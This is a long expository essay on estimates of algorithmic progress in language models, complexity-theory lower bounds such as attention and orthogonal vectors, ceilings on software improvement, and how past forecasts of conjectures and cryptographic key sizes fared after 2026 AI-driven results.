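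In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, and that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

As compute *C* grows, the loss typically falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks like a power of *C*. Suppose this part is *aC*^(−*α*) for an old method and *bC*^(−*β*) for a new one. The compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*) is the old method's compute divided by what the new method needs to reach the same loss:

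*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) · *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If *α* and *β* are equal, the gain is a constant factor. If *β* is larger, the gain grows with the size of the training run, just as an algorithm with a better exponent gains more on larger inputs. Ho and colleagues left changes in the exponents out of their main model because their fits suggested that these changes contributed very little.

### Gains that depend on scale

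Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without various innovations from the period, such as new rules for adjusting the weights. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain individually. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

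The researchers then trained models of different sizes. Around 2017, developers began replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which compares each word with the others. The Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute grew, so its efficiency advantage rose from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer without the later innovations had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one.

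A second gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and the amount of training text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but a 2022 study found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the change of network gave a 352-fold gain and the new division of compute a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations they considered, measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000-fold.

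These figures depend on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to the 2023 level of about 10²². Even so, the experiments are better evidence than the historical fit on whether scale matters, because they varied method and scale independently. In the historical data, newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. These models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. In the same way, merge sort's advantage over an *n*² method grows with the length of the list, even if nobody improves merge sort. The 63 per cent trend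 may therefore continue even if no model becomes more efficient than today's.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with an extreme case. The usual model sets capability equal to *A* · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The extreme case sets it equal to min(*A*, *T*) · *T* instead. With *T* at 1,000, raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 makes capability 100 times greater, but further improvement in *A* has no effect until *T* grows too.

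### Newer estimates

Much of the measured gain may come from better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

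Better text is a different input to the training algorithm, so it isn't an algorithmic speedup in the usual sense. Its gains are also limited, because most of these collections were selected from the same crawl of the web. Patel and Han caution that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, and that their small runs miss innovations that mainly helped by making large runs possible.

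Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result, because almost any successor looks efficient beside them. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which, if repeated every month, would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year.

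*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues found a similar figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence. The price estimate concerns the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found training gains higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

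| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a fixed loss | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Compute to reach a benchmark score, in small runs | 1.57× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of reaching a benchmark score | 3× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a benchmark score | 16× to 60× |
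| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Epoch AI's guess comes from Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, who now thinks almost all existing estimates were misleading about where the gains came from. The choice of estimate greatly affects a forecast. Over five years, a gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to less than tenfold, while tenfold a year compounds to 100,000-fold.

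Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a speed contest that is the closest thing machine learning has to an exact task. Competitors train a language model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as they can and document every record. Even for this contest, nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the training time.

### Theorems about learning from examples

Some lower bounds do apply to learning, but they count examples or queries and assume the worst about the data. One uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a class of yes-or-no functions, it is the largest number *d* such that the class can label some set of *d* inputs in every possible way. The argument goes as follows:

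1. Take *d* such inputs, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a coin. Some function in the class fits the labels whatever they are.
2. Give the learner *d*/2 examples. At least half the inputs remain unseen, and the examples contain no information about their labels.
3. The learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 25 per cent.

A refinement shows that guaranteeing an error of at most *ε* takes a number of examples at least proportional to *d*/*ε*. For instance, the class of functions that check whether a weighted sum of a million inputs is positive has a VC dimension *d* of a million, so half a million examples can't guarantee an error below 25 per cent.

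Real data can be much easier to learn from. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise randomly assigned labels. For networks that flexible, the theory gave no useful guarantee of accuracy on new images, given the number of training images available. Yet the same networks classified new images well when they were trained on the true labels.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends the coin-toss argument to all possible functions. For example, suppose a function labels each of the eight three-bit inputs 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of five inputs, the other three can have any of eight combinations of labels, and any set of predictions gets 1.5 right on average. So no learner is better than another on average over all possible functions. But most of those functions have no pattern and are the kind that Shannon showed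 to need enormous circuits. The theorem doesn't limit how fast a program can learn from English text or photographs, which have patterns.

Another type of bound applies to learners that use only averages over the data. Michael Kearns introduced this statistical query model in 1993, and it roughly describes training that adjusts the weights using an average over many examples. Suppose the label records whether the number of ones in a secret subset of *n* bits is odd or even. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. Because their labels are uncorrelated when the inputs are random, a query can rule out at most about 1/*τ*² subsets if each average can be off by up to *τ*. With 60 bits and an error of 0.001, the learner needs around a trillion queries.

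A program that looks at individual examples can treat each one as an equation and solve the equations together by Gaussian elimination. With slightly more than 60 examples, this takes a few hundred thousand steps. The bound also doesn't cover every form of neural network training. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that a specially built network, trained on one example at a time, can learn anything that a polynomial-time method can learn.

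To turn any of these results into a minimum amount of compute for language models, someone would first have to describe human language as a class of functions, which nobody knows how to do.

### What still supports the limit on attention

The attention step inside a Transformer has an exact definition, so ordinary lower bounds apply to it. Each word has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The output for a query *q* is a weighted average of all the values, where the value with key *k* has weight proportional to e^(*q*·*k*). The score *q*·*k* is found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. A text of *n* words has *n*² pairs of queries and keys, so the direct method takes about *n*² steps.

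In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that an algorithm can approximate attention in little more than *n* steps when the lists have about log *n* numbers, all well below √log *n* in size. They also proved that if the numbers in these lists reach that size, an exponent below 2 would contradict SETH. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta et al., 2026) extends this limit to much shorter lists, also assuming SETH.

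Although SETH is false, the limit still follows from the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis. A method that Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, use for a related problem shows why:

1. Start with two lists of *n* vectors of zeros and ones, and flip every bit in the second list. The score of a vector *x* with a flipped vector *y* then counts the positions where *x* has a 1 and the original *y* has a 0. It equals the number of ones in *x* exactly when the two originals have no 1 in common.
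2. Run attention with the first list as queries, multiplied by a number *β*, and the flipped list as both keys and values.
3. Multiply each output by its original query, position by position, and add up the results. This gives a weighted average of the scores that is at most (ln *n*)/*β* below the highest one, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *β* is slightly more than 2 ln *n*, or about 28 for a million vectors, rounding gives the highest score exactly.
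4. Check whether any query's highest score equals its number of ones.

An attention algorithm with an exponent below 2 would therefore find orthogonal vectors just as fast. According to Huang and Chen, later work extended this limit to lists whose length grows with *n*, however slowly.

The vector hypothesis has less support than it used to. Soon after SETH was refuted, Fischer refuted the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which had also supported the vector hypothesis for vectors of moderate length. The Hyperclique Hypothesis concerned the task of finding a set of points with every possible connection among them, in networks where each connection joins three or more points. When the set has four points and each connection joins three, the new algorithm, which came almost entirely from AI models, takes *n*^3.99999 steps instead of *n*⁴.

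The vector hypothesis still has some support, since the older assumption about formulas with conditions of any length implies it. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes another assumption that would imply the limit for deterministic algorithms, but that assumption is too new to have been tested much. Chukhin proved without any assumption that circuits of fixed depth need at least *n*^(2−*ε*) gates to find orthogonal vectors, for any *ε* > 0. This bound doesn't cover general programs, which don't have to work within a fixed depth.

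For lists of a fixed length *d*, Huang and Chen found an algorithm with exponent 2 − 2/(⌊*d*/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊*d*/2⌋ is *d*/2 rounded down. The exponent is 4/3 for lists of four numbers, but about 1.97 for lists of 128, a common length in language models. At length 128, the step count for a million words falls by a factor of only about 1.5, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

A developer can also avoid the limit by replacing attention. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative with an exponent below 2 and proves that it keeps standard attention's important ability to simulate a broad class of parallel algorithms. Even a proof of the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis would therefore not set a minimum on the compute needed to train a capable language model.

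### Whether hard problems limit AI

The writer Ramez Naam argued from complexity theory that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the argument at length and replies to it. Naam starts from the claim that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard. If designing intelligence takes effort proportional to the square of the level reached, an AI at level 2 could design only an AI at level √2, about 70 per cent of its own level.

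Gwern replies that the AI could simply copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a worse design. Naam's argument is stronger if effort accumulates. Suppose that reaching level *I* takes a total effort of *I*^*p*, and that an AI at level *I* supplies effort at rate *I*. The level then rises at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^(2−*p*)/*p*.

With *p* = 1, growth is exponential. With *p* = 2, as in Naam's example, the level rises at a constant rate, and with *p* = 3 it rises ever more slowly. Growth runs away in a finite time only when *p* is below 1. Naam is therefore right that steeply rising difficulty prevents a runaway, but in this model it never stops progress.

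No complexity class determines *p*, so researchers have to estimate it from how much past research effort has achieved. They usually report 1/*p*, the returns to software research. Epoch AI finds that the estimates lie on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether a runaway is possible.

In a broader version of the argument, AI can't greatly outperform people because the important tasks are NP-hard or worse. Gwern mainly objects that such results concern exact answers to the hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1,904,711 places that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Naam mentions protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard, but in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural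 proteins accurately by learning from known ones.

Gwern adds that a small advantage can have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen, at his peak, in about 94 per cent of games. Ignoring draws, it would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The enormous number of possible games is the same for both sides, so it doesn't predict who wins.

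These objections defeat the general argument, but they don't show that AI has large gains left to make. Gwern also lists ways around a complexity result, roughly from least to most practically important, and puts the failure of an unproved conjecture in the first group. The refutation of ETH fits that ranking, since the new 3-SAT algorithms are useless in practice. Approximation and specialisation, which come later in the list, had already made many hard problems manageable.

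### Ceilings chosen without a theorem

Forecasters who model AI progress over decades still have to decide how far software can improve. Any given computer can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, but nobody can calculate how good it is. Forecasters usually use the human brain as a reference point instead.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when developers could afford to train a comparable model. Her median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated how quickly software would improve.

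In such a forecast, the assumed ceiling on software improvement can determine whether a model ever becomes affordable, while the assumed rate affects the date. Suppose a certain model is a million times too expensive to train, and hardware and larger budgets will make up a factor of 1,000. Software must then supply the remaining factor of 1,000. If it can improve at most 100-fold, the model never becomes affordable, but if it can improve 10,000-fold, the date depends only on how fast the improvements come.

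Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates the remaining gain from software at about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, and possibly more. For chips it estimates about two orders of magnitude with current technology and six if they approach the physical minimum of energy per operation. Unlike the estimate for software, the upper estimate for chips is based on a law of physics.

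Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses human learning to judge how far software is from its limit. The comparison is very uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person uses roughly 10²² to 10²⁶ operations to learn to work as an adult. If a model with similar abilities took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, software could improve at least tenfold on the highest brain estimate and at least 100,000-fold on the lowest.

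The comparison with the brain works like an upper bound on the resources needed for learning, because the brain is one example of an efficient learner. It can show that a certain gain is possible, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. Even the minimum gain is uncertain, because the calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped the brain.

The ceiling matters more for some predictions than for others. Davidson and Houlden think that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress will happen in less than one year. Three years of software progress is a 27-fold gain if software improves threefold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain if it improves tenfold a year. Both gains are so far below the trillion-fold ceiling that moving it to 10 or 14 orders of magnitude would hardly change the prediction. A 100-fold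 ceiling would allow the 27-fold gain but rule out the 1,000-fold gain.

The ceiling matters more for longer forecasts. Threefold yearly gains would use up twelve orders of magnitude in about 25 years, and tenfold gains would do so in 12, but progress would probably slow well before then. Other constraints could also take effect first. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

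## What forecasters predicted, and how they did

It is too early to score most forecasts of how far AI software can improve. But complexity theorists and cryptographers have published forecasts about algorithms for decades, and recent results have settled some of them.

### Williams's probabilities

Theorists usually say which conjectures they believe without saying how strongly. Lipton (2019), in *predicting when pnp is resolved*, remarked that there was little data on any question other than P versus NP. Ryan Williams's essay *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* was an exception, giving a probability for each of the field's main conjectures. Other theorists were already discussing it in February 2018, and it was published in a Springer anniversary volume in October 2019. Williams put P ≠ NP at 80 per cent, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) at 70 per cent and its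 strong version (SETH) at 25 per cent. SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, so the probabilities had to fall in that order.

Even 80 per cent was an unusually low probability to give P ≠ NP. Williams told Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist* that he had started at about 75 per cent and raised it after Scott Aaronson objected. He had doubts because researchers keep finding surprisingly fast algorithms, whereas newly proved lower bounds usually confirm what everyone expected.

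Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, thought that Williams's 20 per cent estimate for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. He argued that pointing to a few past surprises ignores the many theorems that went as expected, much as a gambler might point to past lottery winners. He also said that complexity theory had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. There had been some before then. Hemaspaandra, introducing a poll in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, 2012), listed three majority beliefs from earlier in his career that later theorems had overturned.

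Williams had more specific reasons for doubting SETH. Other NP-complete problems had algorithms far faster than trying every possible solution, and he saw no good reason why satisfiability should be different. One such problem is subset sum, which asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. An algorithm can split the numbers into two halves, list the 2^(*n*/2) possible sums of each half, sort the lists and look for a matching pair. For 60 numbers, it builds two lists of about a billion sums each instead of checking about 10¹⁸ subsets.

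Williams also found his disbelief in SETH useful. According to his slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, one failed attempt to refute it led to a faster algorithm for dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them, and another led to his 2010 circuit lower bound. He called his view a minority opinion but put the chance that anyone would prove him wrong in his lifetime at zero. Proving him wrong would require a proof of SETH, which would also prove P ≠ NP, whereas a sufficiently fast algorithm would be enough to refute SETH.

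### Scoring the settled numbers

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT refuted ETH and SETH. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that, in the same month, OpenAI proved that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory (L = RL). Williams had given L ≠ RL only a 5 per cent chance.

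| Statement | Williams's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| SETH | 25% | False | 0.0625 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | False | 0.0025 |

On ETH and SETH together, Williams averages 0.276, slightly worse than a forecaster who gave each a 50 per cent chance. Adding the third statement improves his average to 0.185. With so few cases, whether he did better than that forecaster depends on which ones are counted. ETH and SETH also aren't independent, since refuting ETH would refute SETH.

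Still, someone who gave both hypotheses 95 per cent would have averaged 0.90. Williams's reputation as a sceptic also comes from his doubts about SETH, since he thought ETH was more likely true than false. If his 70 per cent was well judged, three in ten statements given that probability should turn out false, so one failure is weak evidence against his estimate.

Taken alone, his numbers also imply that the failure of ETH should lower the probability of P ≠ NP from 80 per cent to 33 per cent. If P = NP, then ETH is false, so his 30 per cent for a false ETH consisted of 20 per cent for P = NP and 10 per cent for a false ETH with P ≠ NP, which gives 10/30. But this calculation ignores how ETH failed. The October algorithms only divide the exponent by about √log *n*, which is consistent with P ≠ NP and ETH having been slightly too strong.

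### Polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch has polled theorists and others three times. The later two polls appear in the 2012 column and in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch (2019), *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

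The last column shows almost no trend, although support for P ≠ NP seems to have grown steadily. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know, but Gasarch's 2019 online form offered only two answers, so nobody was counted as undecided. Of the respondents who had seriously worked on the problem, 99 per cent believed P ≠ NP.

The polls also asked when someone would settle the question. Of the 62 people in 2002 who expected an answer before 2100, 17 named a date before 2020 and were wrong. Paul Beame, a respondent in 2012, recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two leading researchers wrongly expected an answer by 2000. Lance Fortnow said in 2019 that he would always answer "50 years in the future", as if the chance were the same every year. That implies about an 18 per cent chance of an answer in the next decade, however long people have already waited.

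Believing that P ≠ NP is different from expecting a proof of it. Gasarch asked people what they would believe if three eminent theorists told them that someone had resolved the question, but not which way. About 80 per cent of those who believed P ≠ NP said they still would. In *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019), he wrote that he would switch to P = NP, because he was more confident that a proof of P ≠ NP was far away than that P ≠ NP was true.

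Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that P ≠ NP. If it is true, she puts the chance of a proof this year at 0.1 per cent. If it is false, she puts the chance that someone finds a polynomial algorithm this year at 1 per cent. If she then hears only that someone has settled the question, she should lower her probability that P ≠ NP to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2), or 29 per cent.

None of the three polls asked about ETH or SETH, so nobody knows how many theorists believed them. In 2019 Beame suggested adding both, and thought it plausible that P ≠ NP while SETH was false. In 2012 the cryptographer Boaz Barak wrote that satisfiability "almost certainly requires exponential time to solve". This is now known to be false for formulas whose conditions have a fixed maximum length, but it remains open when they can have any length.

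A few respondents in 2019 foresaw the part AI would play. Bogdan Grechuk expected that within 20 years a mathematician's role would be to press a button and see whether the computer found a proof. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was still a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers. In November 2026, he admitted on the blog Computational Complexity that he had not imagined that AI would find the proofs themselves in less than five years, and said he had given up predicting what it would prove next.

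### Aaronson's near misses

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), Aaronson argued for putting the probability that P ≠ NP at about 99 per cent. His argument was better than pointing to decades of failed attempts. Researchers had proved thousands of results about what polynomial-time algorithms can do and thousands about which problems are NP-hard. The two sets often came very close, and a single overlap would have proved P = NP, but they never overlapped.

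For example, the set cover problem asks for the fewest subsets that together contain all of *n* items. A simple algorithm always finds a cover at most ln *n* times the size of the smallest, or about 14 times for a million items. Other researchers proved that guaranteeing any fixed percentage better than ln *n* is NP-hard. The two proofs are unrelated but give the same boundary, which Aaronson compared to an invisible electric fence.

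He then used the same kind of argument for a stronger claim, that 3-SAT needs exponential time:

1. Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz and Russell Impagliazzo found an algorithm for a type of two-player game. For a game of size *N*, it takes about *N*^(log *N*) steps, which is 2^((log *N*)²).
2. They also found a way to turn a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into such a game, of size about 2^(√*n*).
3. Combining the two gives an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about 2^((√*n*)²) = 2ⁿ steps, no better than trying every assignment.
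4. If the games had been only slightly smaller, say 2^(*n*^(1/3)), the same calculation would have given 2^(*n*^(2/3)) steps and refuted ETH.

Aaronson thought so many such coincidences would be hard to explain if 3-SAT had a much faster algorithm. But the sizes in this argument are only approximate, so it couldn't rule out a saving as small as that of the October algorithms. The argument still supports the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm reduces the exponent by a fixed power of *n*, but not the more exact conclusion Aaronson drew.

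### Do round numbers predict an optimum?

Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, though few gave a probability. Their main argument was that nothing was known to prevent it, and 2 was also the simplest possible answer. In 2005 Henry Cohn and three co-authors published two conjectures, either of which would have implied an exponent of 2. OpenAI's theorem that the exponent is 9/4 refutes both.

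On 25 October 2026, a month before that theorem, Gasarch asked on the Computational Complexity blog when a result is plausibly optimal. He suggested, half seriously, that the best possible value is likely to be a "pretty" number. By that standard, the August record for matrix multiplication, 2.371177, was too ugly to be final, but 2.25 was pretty enough. He said he would think 2.25 optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days. The proof came on day 30, and Gasarch later wrote that he had never considered that anyone would prove a lower bound.

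His other examples support only half of the rule:

| Result | Pretty? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponent 2.371177 | No | OpenAI improved it |
| Matrix exponent 9/4 | Yes | OpenAI proved it optimal |
| *n* log *n* steps to multiply *n*-bit whole numbers | Yes | OpenAI improved it |
| A round trip at most 1.5 times the shortest | Yes | Three researchers improved it in 2020 |

The last two improvements are tiny, but each proved that a simple number was not optimal. The multiplication algorithm first lowered the exponent of log *n* from 1 to 1 − 2⁻⁸², and others soon lowered it to about 1 − 2⁻¹⁴. The guarantee for round trips fell by 10⁻³⁶.

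An ugly number can be optimal too. The best polynomial-time algorithm for dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them guarantees about 87.856 per cent of the maximum. Researchers had shown that doing better is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, and OpenAI proved that conjecture in October 2026. A forecaster might therefore treat an ugly record as a weak sign of further progress, but a pretty record is no reason to expect that progress has ended.

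### After the refutations

On 1 November Gasarch posted a note he had written two years earlier, in which he said he believed ETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. All three had failed within a month. He had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture, so he scored himself one for four. If he had given each of the four a probability of 90 per cent, his average Brier score would be 0.61.

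Gasarch had already identified a weakness in the three hypotheses in his old note. His strongest reason for believing P ≠ NP was that a polynomial algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. He wanted an equally broad result to support the other hypotheses and doubted that one existed, but he believed them anyway. He has since suggested replacements, such as an exponent of at least 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for all-pairs shortest paths. These have no more theoretical support than the old hypotheses, but they leave more room for error.

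Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi and helped propose SETH, had been more careful. Williams told Peterman that Impagliazzo always stressed that SETH's proposers had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. They wanted to propose something controversial enough to make people think.

In their interview in The Standard, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams disagreed mainly about the future. Paturi expected people to keep shaping and advancing research. Impagliazzo expected AI to do most of the solving, while people verified and explained the results until AI improved further. He said he had "no idea" what research would be like in a year. He foresaw no immediate consequences for most people, but said that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and that later improvements might make stronger encryption necessary.

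### Forecasts built into encryption keys

Cryptographers can't avoid forecasting. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor a large number into its two prime factors, and no useful lower bound guarantees this. In the 2019 poll, 31 per cent of the experts thought that factoring has a polynomial algorithm and 62 per cent thought it doesn't. Anyone who encrypts a document that must stay secret for 20 years has to guess how much faster factoring will become.

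Around 2000 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned this guess into a formula for choosing key sizes. They assumed that:

- the 56-bit DES cipher, which took about 500,000 units of work to break, had been secure enough in 1982 (a unit is a year's work for a machine that executes a million instructions a second);
- the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, and attackers' budgets double every ten years;
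- better algorithms halve the work of factoring a number of a given size every 18 months.

For 2020, growth in hardware and budgets gives attackers 3 × 10¹⁴ units of computing power, about 590 million times what they had in 1982. Better algorithms since 1999 multiply its effect by an assumed 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. Factoring a 512-bit number took about 10,000 units in 1999. Scaling up from there using the running time of the number field sieve, the best factoring algorithm, gives a required length of 1,881 bits for 2020. Without the assumed improvement in algorithms, it would be about 1,380 bits.

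These key sizes include a wide safety margin, so comparing them directly with the largest numbers anyone has factored would be unfair. A better test is to apply the same growth rates to the 512-bit record of August 1999. Together, those rates predict a record of about 1,210 bits in February 2020, or about 840 bits if only hardware and budgets had grown. The actual record was 829 bits.

The close match is partly luck, because a record also depends on how much computing a team uses. But other figures indicate that algorithms improved slowly. Factoring a 768-bit number in 2009 took the equivalent of about 2,000 years on one processor core. Ten years later, factoring a 795-bit number took about 900. The longer number was a little over twice as hard by the formula, so each core had become about five times more effective. That gain includes the effect of faster processors, whereas Lenstra and Verheul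 had expected a 100-fold gain from algorithms alone. The 2019 team did report that, thanks to better variants and settings, the work took much less computation than expected from earlier records.

Lenstra and Verheul made their forecast after two decades in which researchers had repeatedly found better factoring methods. In his own poll answers, Gasarch cites Samuel Wagstaff's explanation of why this stopped. The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve both search for numbers that have only small factors. For a number *N*, their running times have the form

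exp(*c* (ln *N*)^*t* (ln ln *N*)^(1−*t*)),

where *c* is a constant and *t* is ½ for the quadratic sieve and ⅓ for the number field sieve. For a 1,024-bit number, the change in formula saves a factor of roughly 3,000. Nobody had found a method with a smaller *t* since 1995, and Wagstaff argued that no method that relies on such numbers will run in polynomial time. A new idea could still do so.

Underestimating progress could have exposed secrets, while overestimating it would only have made keys longer and encryption slower. Lenstra and Verheul's figure is therefore better read as a cautious allowance than as their best guess.

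### Breaks that no trend predicted

The discrete logarithm problem in a finite field is to find the power to which one given element must be raised to produce another. Some encryption systems relied on its difficulty in fields of small characteristic, which are built from a small prime such as 2 or 3. In 2012 a team solved a case whose field size was a 923-bit number, using 252 processor cores for 148 days. In May 2013 Antoine Joux solved a 6,168-bit case in less than 550 processor-hours. A month later, Joux and three colleagues described an algorithm with a running time of about *n*^(log *n*) for *n*-bit fields, much faster than any known algorithm for factoring. It didn't make the problem easier in the fields of large prime size that most systems use.

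SIDH, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers, failed even faster. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011, and for a decade the best known attacks took exponential time. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST kept a version of it under consideration as a standard. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that broke its smallest recommended version in about an hour on one processor core.

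A warning came in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that some extra information that SIDH users publish about their secret values was enough to break unusual variants of the system. A forecaster who looked only at the best attack on the standard version would have missed this and seen little progress in ten years.

Estimates for quantum computers have fallen more regularly. In 2012, factoring a 2,048-bit number with Shor's algorithm, which takes polynomial time on a quantum computer, seemed to need about a billion physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to fewer than a million in May 2025. Extending the decline from 2012 to 2019 would have predicted about 700,000, although the 2025 result attracted attention as a sudden drop. The saving came mainly from approximate arithmetic,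 denser storage of idle qubits and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that some operations need. The new design is slower, taking up to a week instead of eight hours, so the number of qubits multiplied by the time hardly changed.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their models had found new weaknesses in cryptography. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't yet compare the results with any forecast. Ten people in Gasarch's 2012 poll speculated that an intelligence agency might secretly have a fast factoring algorithm, and nobody did in 2019. Secret results are again a reason not to assume the published record is complete.

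### What the better forecasts had in common

Steady past progress helped forecasters when it came from many small improvements. Forecasts based on processor speeds and budgets were nearly right about the size of the factoring record, and qubit estimates stayed close to their earlier trend. Lenstra and Verheul erred where they treated a few large discoveries as a steady rate of progress. A period without progress was the least informative, because SIDH, 3SUM and ETH each had one shortly before they failed.

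Stating a probability limited the damage from being wrong. It also lets others check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, as with Williams's numbers for ETH and P ≠ NP. Without his essay, almost the only forecasts to score from before 2026 would be votes for or against.

Partial results were better evidence than failed attempts. In 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker form of the Unique Games Conjecture. A reader of Fortnow's post then moved from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true", and that judgment proved correct. Petit's attacks on variants of SIDH were also a correct sign that SIDH itself could be broken. For ETH, nobody had proved a weaker version that would have made the full hypothesis more likely.

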